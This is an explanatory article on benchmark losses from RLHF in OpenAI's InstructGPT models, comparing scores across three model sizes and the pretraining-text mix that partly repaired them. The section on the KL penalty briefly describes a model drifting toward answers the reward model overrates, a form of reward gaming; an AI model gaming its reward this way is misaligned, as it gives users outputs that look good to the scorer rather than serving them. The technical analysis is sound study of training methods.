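# Capability losses from RLHF and how they vary with model size

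## How a capability loss from RLHF is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. AI companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. It can also lower the model's scores on standard tests of reading, reasoning and translation. In 2022 OpenAI reported such losses for InstructGPT, a family of models in three sizes, and Anthropic reported that RLHF hurt its small models and helped its large ones. In OpenAI's table, however, the largest losses are mostly in the largest model. The problem goes away as models grow only if Anthropic's pattern holds in general. Comparing the two results requires knowing what the training does to a model and how a test turns the model's output into a number.

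### From base model to RLHF

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. It can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from OpenAI's GPT-3 base models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In an example they picked to illustrate the problem, the largest GPT-3 was given a prompt in French requesting a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories.

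Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step after pretraining. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The base model then trained on these answers by predicting them token by token, much as it had trained on web pages.

OpenAI next trained a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score. (Anthropic's papers call this network a preference model.) Contractors supplied the training data by ranking between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained the network on pairs of answers from these rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The first answer's score minus the second's represents the log odds that a person prefers the first, so a difference of zero means an even chance and a difference of one means about 73 percent. OpenAI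 used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, which makes the sizes easier to compare.

In the last step, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because no person reads these answers, the model can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI guarded against this by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows as the model comes to favor tokens that are improbable under a reference model. Training therefore favors an unusual answer only if the reward model scores it much higher than a more ordinary one. OpenAI used the SFT model as the reference, so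 the penalty does nothing to restore an ability that SFT has already damaged.

The reward also does little to preserve skills that the prompts rarely require. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of OpenAI customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

### The four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Ouyang and colleagues named four on which RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores.

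SQuADv2 tests whether a model can answer questions from a paragraph and recognize when the paragraph holds no answer. To build it, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) took an existing set of reading questions and paid crowdworkers to write over 50,000 more that look answerable but are not. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called. The paragraph doesn't give the name, but a careless reader will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. About half of the 11,873 questions that OpenAI used are unanswerable, and the correct response to them is to decline. A program that declined every question would score about 50 out of 100, so a model that scores in the forties does worse than that program.

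*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tests reading combined with simple arithmetic, counting and sorting. It has 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and could submit only those that an existing reading program got wrong. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question is how many dollars above the estimate it sold for. The answer, 4,300,000, isn't in the passage and has to be calculated.

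Both reading tests use a score called F1, which measures how far the words of the reply overlap with the words of the correct answer. One way to write it is

F1 = 2 × (words in common) ÷ (words in the reply + words in the correct answer),

usually multiplied by 100. A reply that matches the answer exactly gets 100. Missing words lower the score, and so do extra ones. Dua and colleagues added a rule for DROP that sets the score to zero when the numbers in the reply differ from those in the answer. On an unanswerable SQuADv2 question, Rajpurkar and colleagues give full marks for declining and nothing for any other response.

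Each HellaSwag item is a short description with four possible continuations, one of which is plausible. In OpenAI's sample item, people are doing jumps on water skis behind a boat. In one continuation, somebody rides the boat's waves, and in another, the skiers fall on a rock surface. The metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the right continuation. Random guessing averages 25 percent.

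The fourth benchmark is a set of 1,500 French sentences with English translations from WMT 2015, an annual machine translation competition. The metric, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the single words and short word sequences in the model's translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a deduction for translations that are too short. BLEU is crude because it can give an accurate translation a low score. For one sentence in the set, "My wages are reasonable, nothing lavish" is a fair translation, but it would match almost nothing in a reference that reads "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly."

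### Prompts and scoring

The same model can get different scores on the same questions, depending on how the tester presents them. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains the question, usually with a line of instruction. In few-shot testing, it also contains worked examples. OpenAI used four extra passages for each of the reading tests and 15 items for HellaSwag and for translation. Examples help even before RLHF, as the 175B base model scored 27.5 on DROP zero-shot and 35.3 few-shot. The two settings are slightly less distinct in SQuADv2, because OpenAI's prompt can list earlier questions about the same paragraph with their answers.

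Small choices about how questions are formatted can also affect scores. In the Anthropic paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a long set of sample conversations with a polite assistant before each question in Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Scores fell slightly, but changing the formatting of the questions affected them much more.

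Then there is the matter of what exactly the tester scores. For SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the model writes a reply and a program compares it with the correct one. OpenAI had the model choose the most probable token at every step and cut the reply off at the first line break. For HellaSwag the model writes nothing. The tester computes how probable each of the four continuations is under the model, averages over tokens so that long continuations don't suffer for their length, and takes the winner as the model's choice. (Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they picked the option with the lowest average log probability. This is evidently a slip for the highest.)

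When a test scores generated replies, a model can lose points for how it phrases a correct answer. OpenAI's sample DROP item gives the age breakdown of a city's population, and the question is which age group is the second largest. The correct answer is "25 to 44." Suppose a model has learned from its human judges to answer in full sentences, and writes "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The scoring program ignores articles, so the reply has ten words, the answer has three, and they share three. F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ 13, or 46 out of 100, so the model loses more than half the marks even though it read the passage correctly.

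Other habits lower the score more. If a model writes a courtesy on one line and the answer on the next, it gets no credit, because the tester discards everything after the line break. On SQuADv2, OpenAI's prompt specifies the reply "Not in background" for questions without an answer. A polite explanation that the passage doesn't contain the answer will get little or no credit, even though it shows that the model understood the task. There is some reason to expect RLHF to produce such habits. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and suspected that their instructions to the contractors had encouraged this.

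A drop in F1 caused by wordier answers matters to someone whose software expects a bare answer, but it isn't a loss of knowledge, and the F1 score alone can't distinguish the two. Few-shot testing helps somewhat because the examples show the model what form of answer is wanted, so a loss that persists is harder to attribute to form. HellaSwag is even less sensitive to form because the model ranks four given continuations instead of writing a reply. But RLHF also changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary prose, which could change the ranking without any loss of common sense.

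### The size of a loss

Researchers measure a capability regression by subtracting the base model's score from the score of the trained model of the same size. A negative result is a regression. The sizes have to match because larger base models start from higher scores. On zero-shot HellaSwag, for example, the three GPT-3 models scored 54.9, 67.3 and 78.1 percent, from smallest to largest. The difference reflects all of the training, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, researchers would subtract the SFT model's score instead.

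Sampling error matters little on the larger tests. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, so a score near 78 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

A capability loss can be measured in points or as a share of the starting score, and the choice can change which model size appears to lose more. On zero-shot DROP, the 6B base model scored 19.96 and the finished InstructGPT model of that size scored 10.64, a loss of 9.32 points, or about 47%. At 175B, the score fell from 27.53 to 15.23, a loss of 12.30 points, or about 45%.

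| Model size | Base model | InstructGPT | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | 19.96 | 10.64 | 9.32 | 47% |
| 175B | 27.53 | 15.23 | 12.30 | 45% |

The larger model lost more points but a slightly smaller share of its original score. A claim that the loss grows or shrinks with model size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. Shares can also mislead on tests where guessing scores well. On HellaSwag, where blind guessing scores about 25 percent, a fall from 55 to 50 percent is a loss of 9 percent of the score but a sixth of the margin over guessing.

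### The alignment tax

OpenAI called its losses an "alignment tax," alignment being the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The phrase predates InstructGPT. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at the EA Global conference in San Francisco, and quotes him describing the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." According to the entry, Christiano attributed the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano later posted the talk and its slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and the researcher Rohin Shah defined the term in a comment there as "extra technical cost for safety."

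*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divides the alignment tax into three kinds: a method can make the model perform worse, it can take money and labor to develop, and it can delay release. InstructGPT needed little additional compute, with 60 petaflop/s-days for the final training of the 175B model against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. Benchmark regressions are a performance tax. For them, "alignment tax" means the sum or average of the regressions over a set of tests, so its size depends on which tests are included. Leike would prefer to measure how much extra compute it takes to recover the lost performance. By that measure, the tax is 100 percent if the trained model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's score.

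OpenAI cared about the tax because, as Ouyang and colleagues argued, people have a reason to use an unaligned model for any task that an aligned model does worse. They might never adopt a technique with a high tax, and they would have the same incentive with much more capable systems. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he granted that the products also differed in other ways.

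Most customers of a language model had more reason to choose the RLHF model than the base model. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of the 175B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. Leike counted ease of use as a large negative alignment tax, meaning a benefit of alignment, that standard benchmarks fail to capture. Customers are most tempted to stay with the base model when their work resembles the benchmark tasks, such as translating documents or extracting short answers from them.

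## InstructGPT's losses at three model sizes

RLHF made OpenAI's models much worse at work of this kind. Before OpenAI found a partial fix, its 175B model scored lower on French-to-English translation after reinforcement learning than the 1.3B base model did. Contractors still strongly favored the trained models. They preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3. Even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, they preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers 71 percent of the time. The fix made little difference to these preferences, so they largely apply to the models without it too.

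### How OpenAI trained the models

Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions of each model with PPO. The version they called InstructGPT also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The other version, plain PPO, shows the capability losses from reinforcement learning without this added text. The scores below are for plain PPO, which is why the DROP losses differ from those given earlier for InstructGPT.

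The reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, all of them from OpenAI's customers. At every model size OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, each a single scored reply to one prompt, so a typical prompt came up about eight times. For each reply, the training tried to maximize

reward model's score − 0.02 × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model).

The second term, the KL penalty, is fairly weak at this setting. Suppose a reply is 100 tokens long and the trained model makes each token about 1.65 times as probable as the reference model does. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.5 per token, or 50 for the whole reply, and the penalty is one point. A reply that people would prefer more than about 73 percent of the time gains enough reward to outweigh this penalty. A moderate gain in preference can therefore offset the penalty for a considerable change in style.

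The reference model was also the starting point for the reinforcement learning. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3 for two passes through the contractors' example answers, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. Even plain PPO therefore began from a model with some protection against forgetting.

The 175B model was trained with the shared 6B reward model, which was about 1/29 its size. OpenAI avoided a 175B reward model because training one was less stable and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

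Before training the reward model on human rankings, OpenAI trained the underlying network on several public language tests, including DROP, mostly for historical reasons. Other starting points gave similar results. This earlier training did not protect performance on DROP, because few of the customers' prompts resembled a reading test. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6 percent of the prompts, and requests to extract information from a text made up 1.9 percent.

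### Scores before and after

In the table, the number before each arrow is GPT-3's score and the number after it is plain PPO's.

| Benchmark | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 51.97 → 45.37 | 58.66 → 47.42 | 64.30 → 43.68 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 58.86 → 48.11 | 62.33 → 52.34 | 69.75 → 51.95 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 17.68 → 14.70 | 19.96 → 12.34 | 27.53 → 13.08 |
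| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 25.43 → 21.61 | 30.08 → 27.11 | 35.27 → 27.78 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 30.65 → 19.85 | 34.99 → 25.22 | 38.92 → 24.16 |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 31.37 → 21.65 | 35.49 → 29.96 | 39.93 → 26.58 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 54.9 → 50.7 | 67.3 → 64.6 | 78.1 → 74.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 55.0 → 53.0 | 67.7 → 67.1 | 79.1 → 75.9 |

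All 24 scores fell. Ouyang and colleagues left these values unchanged when they published the paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of InstructGPT that it didn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests, but this can only apply to the repaired models.

The zero-shot SQuADv2 scores are especially poor. All three trained models scored below the roughly 50 points a model would get by declining to answer every question, and the largest model scored lowest.

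### Losses by model size

The next table shows how the losses vary with model size, which Ouyang and colleagues didn't calculate. Each loss is the base model's score minus the trained model's score, and the figure in parentheses is the loss as a share of the base model's score.

| Benchmark | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 6.6 (13%) | 11.2 (19%) | 20.6 (32%) |
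| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 10.8 (18%) | 10.0 (16%) | 17.8 (26%) |
| DROP | zero-shot | 3.0 (17%) | 7.6 (38%) | 14.5 (52%) |
| DROP | few-shot | 3.8 (15%) | 3.0 (10%) | 7.5 (21%) |
| French to English | zero-shot | 10.8 (35%) | 9.8 (28%) | 14.8 (38%) |
| French to English | few-shot | 9.7 (31%) | 5.5 (16%) | 13.4 (33%) |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 4.2 (8%) | 2.7 (4%) | 3.8 (5%) |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 2.0 (4%) | 0.6 (1%) | 3.2 (4%) |
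| Average of the four | zero-shot | 6.1 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Average of the four | few-shot | 6.6 | 4.8 | 10.5 |

The 175B model lost the most in seven of the eight benchmark rows, whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the model's score. This is the reverse of the pattern that Anthropic reported the same year. The exception is zero-shot HellaSwag, where the smallest model lost 4.2 points and the largest 3.8, a gap that sampling error could easily produce. If the loss is measured as a share of the margin over random guessing, the smallest model lost the most on HellaSwag with either kind of prompt. HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence for any size trend.

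On the other three benchmarks, the largest model clearly lost the most, but losses didn't rise steadily with size. The 6B model lost the least in six of the eight rows, including every few-shot row. Losses grew with each step up in size only on zero-shot SQuADv2 and zero-shot DROP. The average few-shot loss was 6.6 points for the smallest model, 4.8 for the 6B model and 10.5 for the largest, though these averages are crude because a point of BLEU and a point of F1 measure different things.

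PPO also reduced the benefit of model size on some tasks. Before PPO, the 175B model led the 1.3B model by 12.3 points on zero-shot SQuADv2 and by 9.9 on zero-shot DROP. After PPO, it trailed by 1.7 and 1.6 points. Its zero-shot lead in translation fell by about half, from 8.3 points to 4.3, while its lead on HellaSwag hardly changed, from 23.2 points to 23.6. Adding worked examples to the prompt restored some of the larger model's advantage after PPO, giving it a lead of 3.8 points on SQuADv2 and 6.2 on DROP.

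### Benchmarks that rose

Ouyang and colleagues ran other tests, and some scores went up. In QuAC, the model answers a conversational series of questions about a paragraph. In WSC it identifies the noun a pronoun refers to, in RTE it determines whether a conclusion follows from a passage, and in SST it classifies a snippet of text, such as a line about a film, as positive or negative. Summaries are scored with ROUGE-L, which measures their overlap with reference summaries and is shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives plain PPO's score minus GPT-3's, in points.

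| Benchmark | Items | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,306 | zero-shot | −3.1 | −0.6 | −8.0 |
| QuAC | 7,306 | few-shot | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 |
| WSC | 104 | zero-shot | +9.6 | +1.9 | −5.7 |
| WSC | 104 | few-shot | +3.8 | −5.8 | −14.4 |
| RTE | 277 | zero-shot | −4.7 | +9.1 | +14.1 |
| RTE | 277 | few-shot | +2.1 | −9.7 | +9.7 |
| SST | 872 | zero-shot | +22.5 | +20.4 | +2.2 |
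| SST | 872 | few-shot | −4.8 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Summaries | see below | one setting | +3.6 | +3.4 | +3.1 |

On QuAC, as on the other reading tests, all three models lost points, the 175B model the most and the 6B model the least. On RTE, by contrast, the largest model gained 14.1 points zero-shot and 9.7 few-shot. WSC has so few items that most of its score changes could be noise, although the 14.4-point drop at 175B is more than twice its standard error.

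RLHF both helped and hurt performance on SST, depending on whether the prompt included examples. In zero-shot testing, the two smaller base models scored only about 60 percent on a choice between two labels, and PPO raised them above 80. With 15 worked examples in the prompt, the same base models scored 84 and 93 percent, and PPO lowered both by about five points. The small base models could probably judge sentiment but didn't follow the instruction when it came without examples. RLHF probably fixed that but made them somewhat worse at judging sentiment.

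The summary row covers two tests, one with 2,354 news articles and one with 2,500 Reddit posts. The paper reports the same scores on both tests, to three decimals, for all twelve models. This must be a copying error, and the NeurIPS version repeats it. Summaries probably improved on at least one of the tests, but the gain should count only once.

Truthfulness also rose, but by an uncertain amount. TruthfulQA consists of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With sample questions and answers in the prompt, the share of the 175B model's replies that an automatic judge rated both true and informative rose from 25 to 75 percent. Human raters found only small improvements. In the NeurIPS version, Ouyang and colleagues thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains.

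Apart from summarization and TruthfulQA, there are eight benchmarks, each run with two kinds of prompt at three model sizes. Of these 48 comparisons, 37 show a loss, ten a gain and one no change. The losses are widespread but don't amount to a general decline in ability. One of the paper's captions describes the 175B model's zero-shot regressions as consistent, which is an overstatement because its scores on RTE and SST rose.

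### How much of the loss is in the form of the answer

The largest losses came on tests that score a written reply, where adding extra words and cutting the reply off at the first line break can lower the score of a correct answer. The 175B model lost much less on tests where it chose among given options, dropping three to four points on HellaSwag and none on RTE or SST. Reply format can't explain all of the losses, because HellaSwag involves no written reply and the zero-shot loss there is about six times its standard error.

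If the losses came mainly from the form of the answers, worked examples in the prompt should reduce them. On DROP, examples cut the 175B model's loss from 14.5 points to 7.5 and the 6B model's from 7.6 to 3.0. But on SQuADv2, the 175B model still lost 17.8 points with examples, and the 1.3B model lost more with examples than without. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the regressions were particularly clear in few-shot testing. More scores did fall few-shot (20 of 24) than zero-shot (17 of 24), but the 175B model's losses on all four main benchmarks were larger zero-shot.

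The SQuADv2 results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A lower score could mean that a model invents answers to unanswerable questions, or that it declines to answer them but words its reply differently from the expected one. OpenAI released samples of its models' replies on the tests that require writing, so a researcher could check for both.

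How different a test's prompts are from the training prompts also matters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's dialogue model, Sparrow. Most of Sparrow's reinforcement learning used a dialogue prompt, so a standard benchmark prompt would have been very unlike its training. DeepMind therefore rewrote the questions as turns in a dialogue. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it found a negligible alignment tax compared with Sparrow's base model, Chinchilla, under the same dialogue prompt.

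DeepMind's result makes a formatting effect more plausible, but it can't settle whether one contributed to InstructGPT's losses. The models and the training differed, and MMLU resembles the multiple-choice tests on which OpenAI's 175B model also lost little. OpenAI's models were probably also more familiar with test formats, because its contractors had written some training prompts that consisted of an instruction followed by several examples, much like a few-shot benchmark prompt.

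### Supervised training or reinforcement learning

The paper also gives scores for SFT models. The zero-shot SQuADv2 figures show why these scores can't be used to separate the two stages.

| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 51.97 | 58.66 | 64.30 |
| Published SFT model | 36.88 | 46.53 | 57.67 |
| Plain PPO | 45.37 | 47.42 | 43.68 |

The PPO model scored 8.5 points higher than the published SFT model at 1.3B and 14.0 points lower at 175B, but these differences don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO started from other SFT models. OpenAI trained the published ones for 16 epochs on the contractors' answers, and the ones that went into PPO for only two, with pretraining text mixed in. The published models therefore probably differ more from GPT-3. The 1.3B model that entered PPO may well have scored above 45, in which case reinforcement learning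 lowered its score. OpenAI didn't publish benchmark scores for the starting models, so the loss can't be divided between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered zero-shot SQuADv2 scores by 15.1, 12.1 and 6.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Across the eight rows of the four main benchmarks, the 1.3B SFT model did worst relative to its base model in five and the 175B model in three. With plain PPO, the 175B model did worst in seven. Fine-tuning in itself doesn't harm the largest model most, so the 175B model's worse results than the smaller models under PPO must come from something in the PPO recipe, which includes its own short round of supervised training.

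### One trained model per size

Each plain PPO score comes from a single trained model. Ouyang and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set how far the parameters move at each update, and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that people rated highest on a seven-point scale, without using benchmark scores to choose it. They don't report training several plain PPO models that differed only in random seed, which would show how much scores vary by chance. They used three seeds in one experiment on these benchmarks, but only with the repaired method at 1.3B.

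The paper's error bars don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. Ouyang and colleagues answered yes on the NeurIPS checklist when asked whether they reported error bars, for instance with respect to the random seed. But the benchmark charts have no error bars for translation because the scoring software doesn't report them, which makes sense only if the bars reflect the limited number of test questions. A second training run with a different seed could produce scores well outside them.

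The seven rows in which the 175B model lost most all describe the same checkpoint, so one unlucky run at 175B could have produced the whole pattern. There is no fourth size to check the pattern against, and the gap between 6B and 175B is wide.

The three models also differed in how they were trained. Ouyang and colleagues tried PPO learning rates from 2.55 to 25.5 millionths at 1.3B and 6B, where plain PPO runs above 8.05 millionths diverged. At 175B they had the resources to try only two rates, 2.55 and 3.74 millionths. In the supervised training before PPO, the 6B model had twice the learning rate of the 1.3B model and four times that of the 175B model, and the 175B model trained on batches of 8 examples while the others used batches of 32. Separate tuning is normal because different sizes need different settings, but it means the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

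On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 175B model lost 20.6 points and the 6B model lost 11.2. That 9.4-point gap is less likely to be due to chance than the few-shot gap of 0.8 points between the two smaller models, but estimating how much less likely would require repeated runs. Outsiders couldn't do those runs because OpenAI didn't release the code and data needed to reproduce the experiment.

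## Mixing pretraining text into PPO: how much of the loss it repaired

OpenAI partly fixed the losses by continuing to train the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, or mixing some of the old training data in with the new. Ouyang and colleagues called their version PPO-ptx. At 175B parameters, it recovered about three quarters of the few-shot losses on DROP and translation and all of them on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag. The zero-shot results varied more, and on DROP it recovered only 15 percent of the loss.

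### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx adds one term to the quantity that plain PPO maximizes. The full quantity is

average of [ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(z) ].

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's replies y. The second is over passages z, which OpenAI drew at random from GPT-3's training data. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, the SFT model from which PPO started.

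The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score. OpenAI shifted these scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero, which means a reply with a positive score beat the average contractor answer. The next term is the KL penalty, with β set to 0.02 as in plain PPO.

The last term is the log probability of a passage of ordinary text, the same quantity that pretraining raised. OpenAI set γ to 27.8, while a γ of zero gives plain PPO. Rewards and log probabilities are in different units, so this value doesn't mean that pretraining text counts 28 times as much as human preferences. Unlike the KL penalty, this term doesn't involve the SFT model, so it can restore an ability that supervised fine-tuning has damaged.

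### One update, step by step

Training uses batches of 512 episodes. After scoring the replies and subtracting the KL penalty, the program splits the batch at random into eight minibatches of 64 episodes and trains on each in turn.

For each minibatch, the program computes two gradients. A gradient gives the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would raise some quantity fastest. The PPO gradient comes from the minibatch's 64 replies and would make those that earned more reward than expected more probable. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 percent within one batch. The pretraining gradient comes from 512 passages of pretraining text, eight for each reply, and would make those passages more probable. The program multiplies the pretraining gradient by 27.8, adds it to the PPO gradient, and uses the sum to update the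 parameters. After the eighth minibatch, the model writes 512 new replies.

A run of 256,000 episodes has 500 batches and 4,000 updates, and it uses about two million passages of pretraining text. When a change would raise the reward but make ordinary text much less probable, the gradient from the pretraining text partly cancels the gradient from the reward. It does not oppose changes that raise the reward without affecting text prediction.

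### Why a stronger KL penalty is no substitute

PPO already had a penalty to limit how far the model drifts from the reference model. Raising its coefficient, β, would be a simpler fix, but a large β can make the penalty outweigh the reward. Suppose a reply has a reward of 1.2, meaning people would prefer it about 77 percent of the time to an answer that scores zero. Suppose also that the log of the probability ratio is 5, so the trained model is about 150 times as likely as the reference model to write this reply. At β = 0.02, the penalized reward is 1.2 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.1. At β = 2, it is 1.2 − 2 × 5 = −8.8.

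By comparison, a dull reply that earns zero reward and is equally probable under both models has a penalized reward of zero at either setting. Training favors the better reply under the weak penalty, but favors the dull one by a wide margin under the strong penalty. At β = 2, a reward of 1.2 offsets the penalty only up to a log-ratio of 0.6. In a 100-token reply, the model reaches that limit by making each token 0.6 percent more probable, so it can hardly learn anything about what people prefer.

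Even then, the penalty would protect only some of the model's abilities, because it compares the two models only on replies to customers' prompts. Over 96 percent of OpenAI's prompt data was in English. If two versions of the trained model behaved identically on every customer's prompt, but one could no longer translate French, they would receive the same reward and penalty, whatever the value of β. Plain PPO's objective would therefore not favor the version that can still translate French. The same parameters are used for English replies and for translation, so an update that improves the replies can damage translation, and the penalty would not measure that damage.

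The pretraining term does differ between the two versions. GPT-3 learned French from its pretraining data, so random passages from that data will include some French, and the version that has lost its French will assign those passages a lower probability.

### OpenAI's sweeps on the 1.3B model

Ouyang and colleagues compared the two remedies by training 1.3B models at a range of settings. Models trained with γ at 20 or higher recovered their losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. The reward model's scores on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but human ratings barely depended on the exact value of γ. Some tasks were more sensitive to γ than others. OpenAI chose 27.8 because it seemed to work at all three model sizes.

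To test the KL penalty alone, OpenAI set the pretraining coefficient γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient β as high as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. The reference model in these runs was GPT-3, so damage from SFT to the reference can't explain the failure. Using the model that PPO started from as the reference gave similar results.

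PPO-ptx still needs some KL penalty, because training on pretraining text doesn't keep the model from drifting into outputs that the reward model overrates. Human ratings were best with a KL coefficient (β) of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

OpenAI also trained the 1.3B model with pretraining text mixed in for 512,000 episodes, twice the normal length, using three random seeds. On both reading tests, the model started above GPT-3's score and ended slightly below it. Mixing in pretraining text evidently slowed the forgetting but didn't stop it. The high starting scores suggest that the short round of supervised training before PPO hadn't harmed these two abilities at 1.3B, and that the damage came during reinforcement learning.

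OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to test values of γ in these sweeps, so good results on those two benchmarks are partly a product of the tuning. Translation and HellaSwag are a fairer check. The reported recovery also probably applies only to few-shot prompts. The finished 1.3B model's zero-shot scores were nearly the same with and without the pretraining text, at 45.46 and 45.37 on SQuADv2 and 14.71 and 14.70 on DROP.

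### What the mix cost

With eight pretraining passages per episode, training took twice as long as plain PPO. OpenAI chose eight as a compromise. At a ratio of four, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse over the course of training. At a ratio of 32, early experiments showed better human ratings, but training took several times as long. If the doubling also holds at 175B, the mix accounts for about half of the 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI spent on the final run. That half is less than 1 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

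The pretraining text also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Contractors' preferences changed little, except on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 models, where the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Truthfulness declined more. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA replies that the automatic judge rated both true and informative when the prompt contained sample questions and answers.

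| Model | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Plain PPO | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| PPO-ptx | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

OpenAI ran TruthfulQA with three kinds of prompt at each of three model sizes, and mixing in pretraining text lowered the score in seven of the nine cases. The automatic judge overstated PPO's gains, so it may overstate this decline too. But human raters also found the 1.3B PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful and informative than GPT-3 of the same size, while the other PPO and PPO-ptx models improved on GPT-3.

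Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing in pretraining text may make undesirable behavior more likely on some tasks if the text contains that behavior. They suggested filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it. Internet text repeats many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so further training on it could undo part of what the model learned from human feedback.

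### How much of the 175B model's loss came back

The share of a loss that the mix recovered is

(PPO-ptx score − plain PPO score) ÷ (GPT-3 score − plain PPO score).

A share of 100 percent means the model is back at GPT-3's level, and a higher share means it scores above GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report the scores but not these shares.

| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 175B | Plain PPO | PPO-ptx | Share recovered |
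|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
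| HellaSwag (% correct) | few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |

With pretraining text mixed into PPO, the HellaSwag score exceeded GPT-3's by 2.6 points zero-shot and 2.9 few-shot, several times the standard error. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the gain. They also don't report a control in which GPT-3 trained on the same two million passages without reinforcement learning, which would show whether the additional text is enough to produce it.

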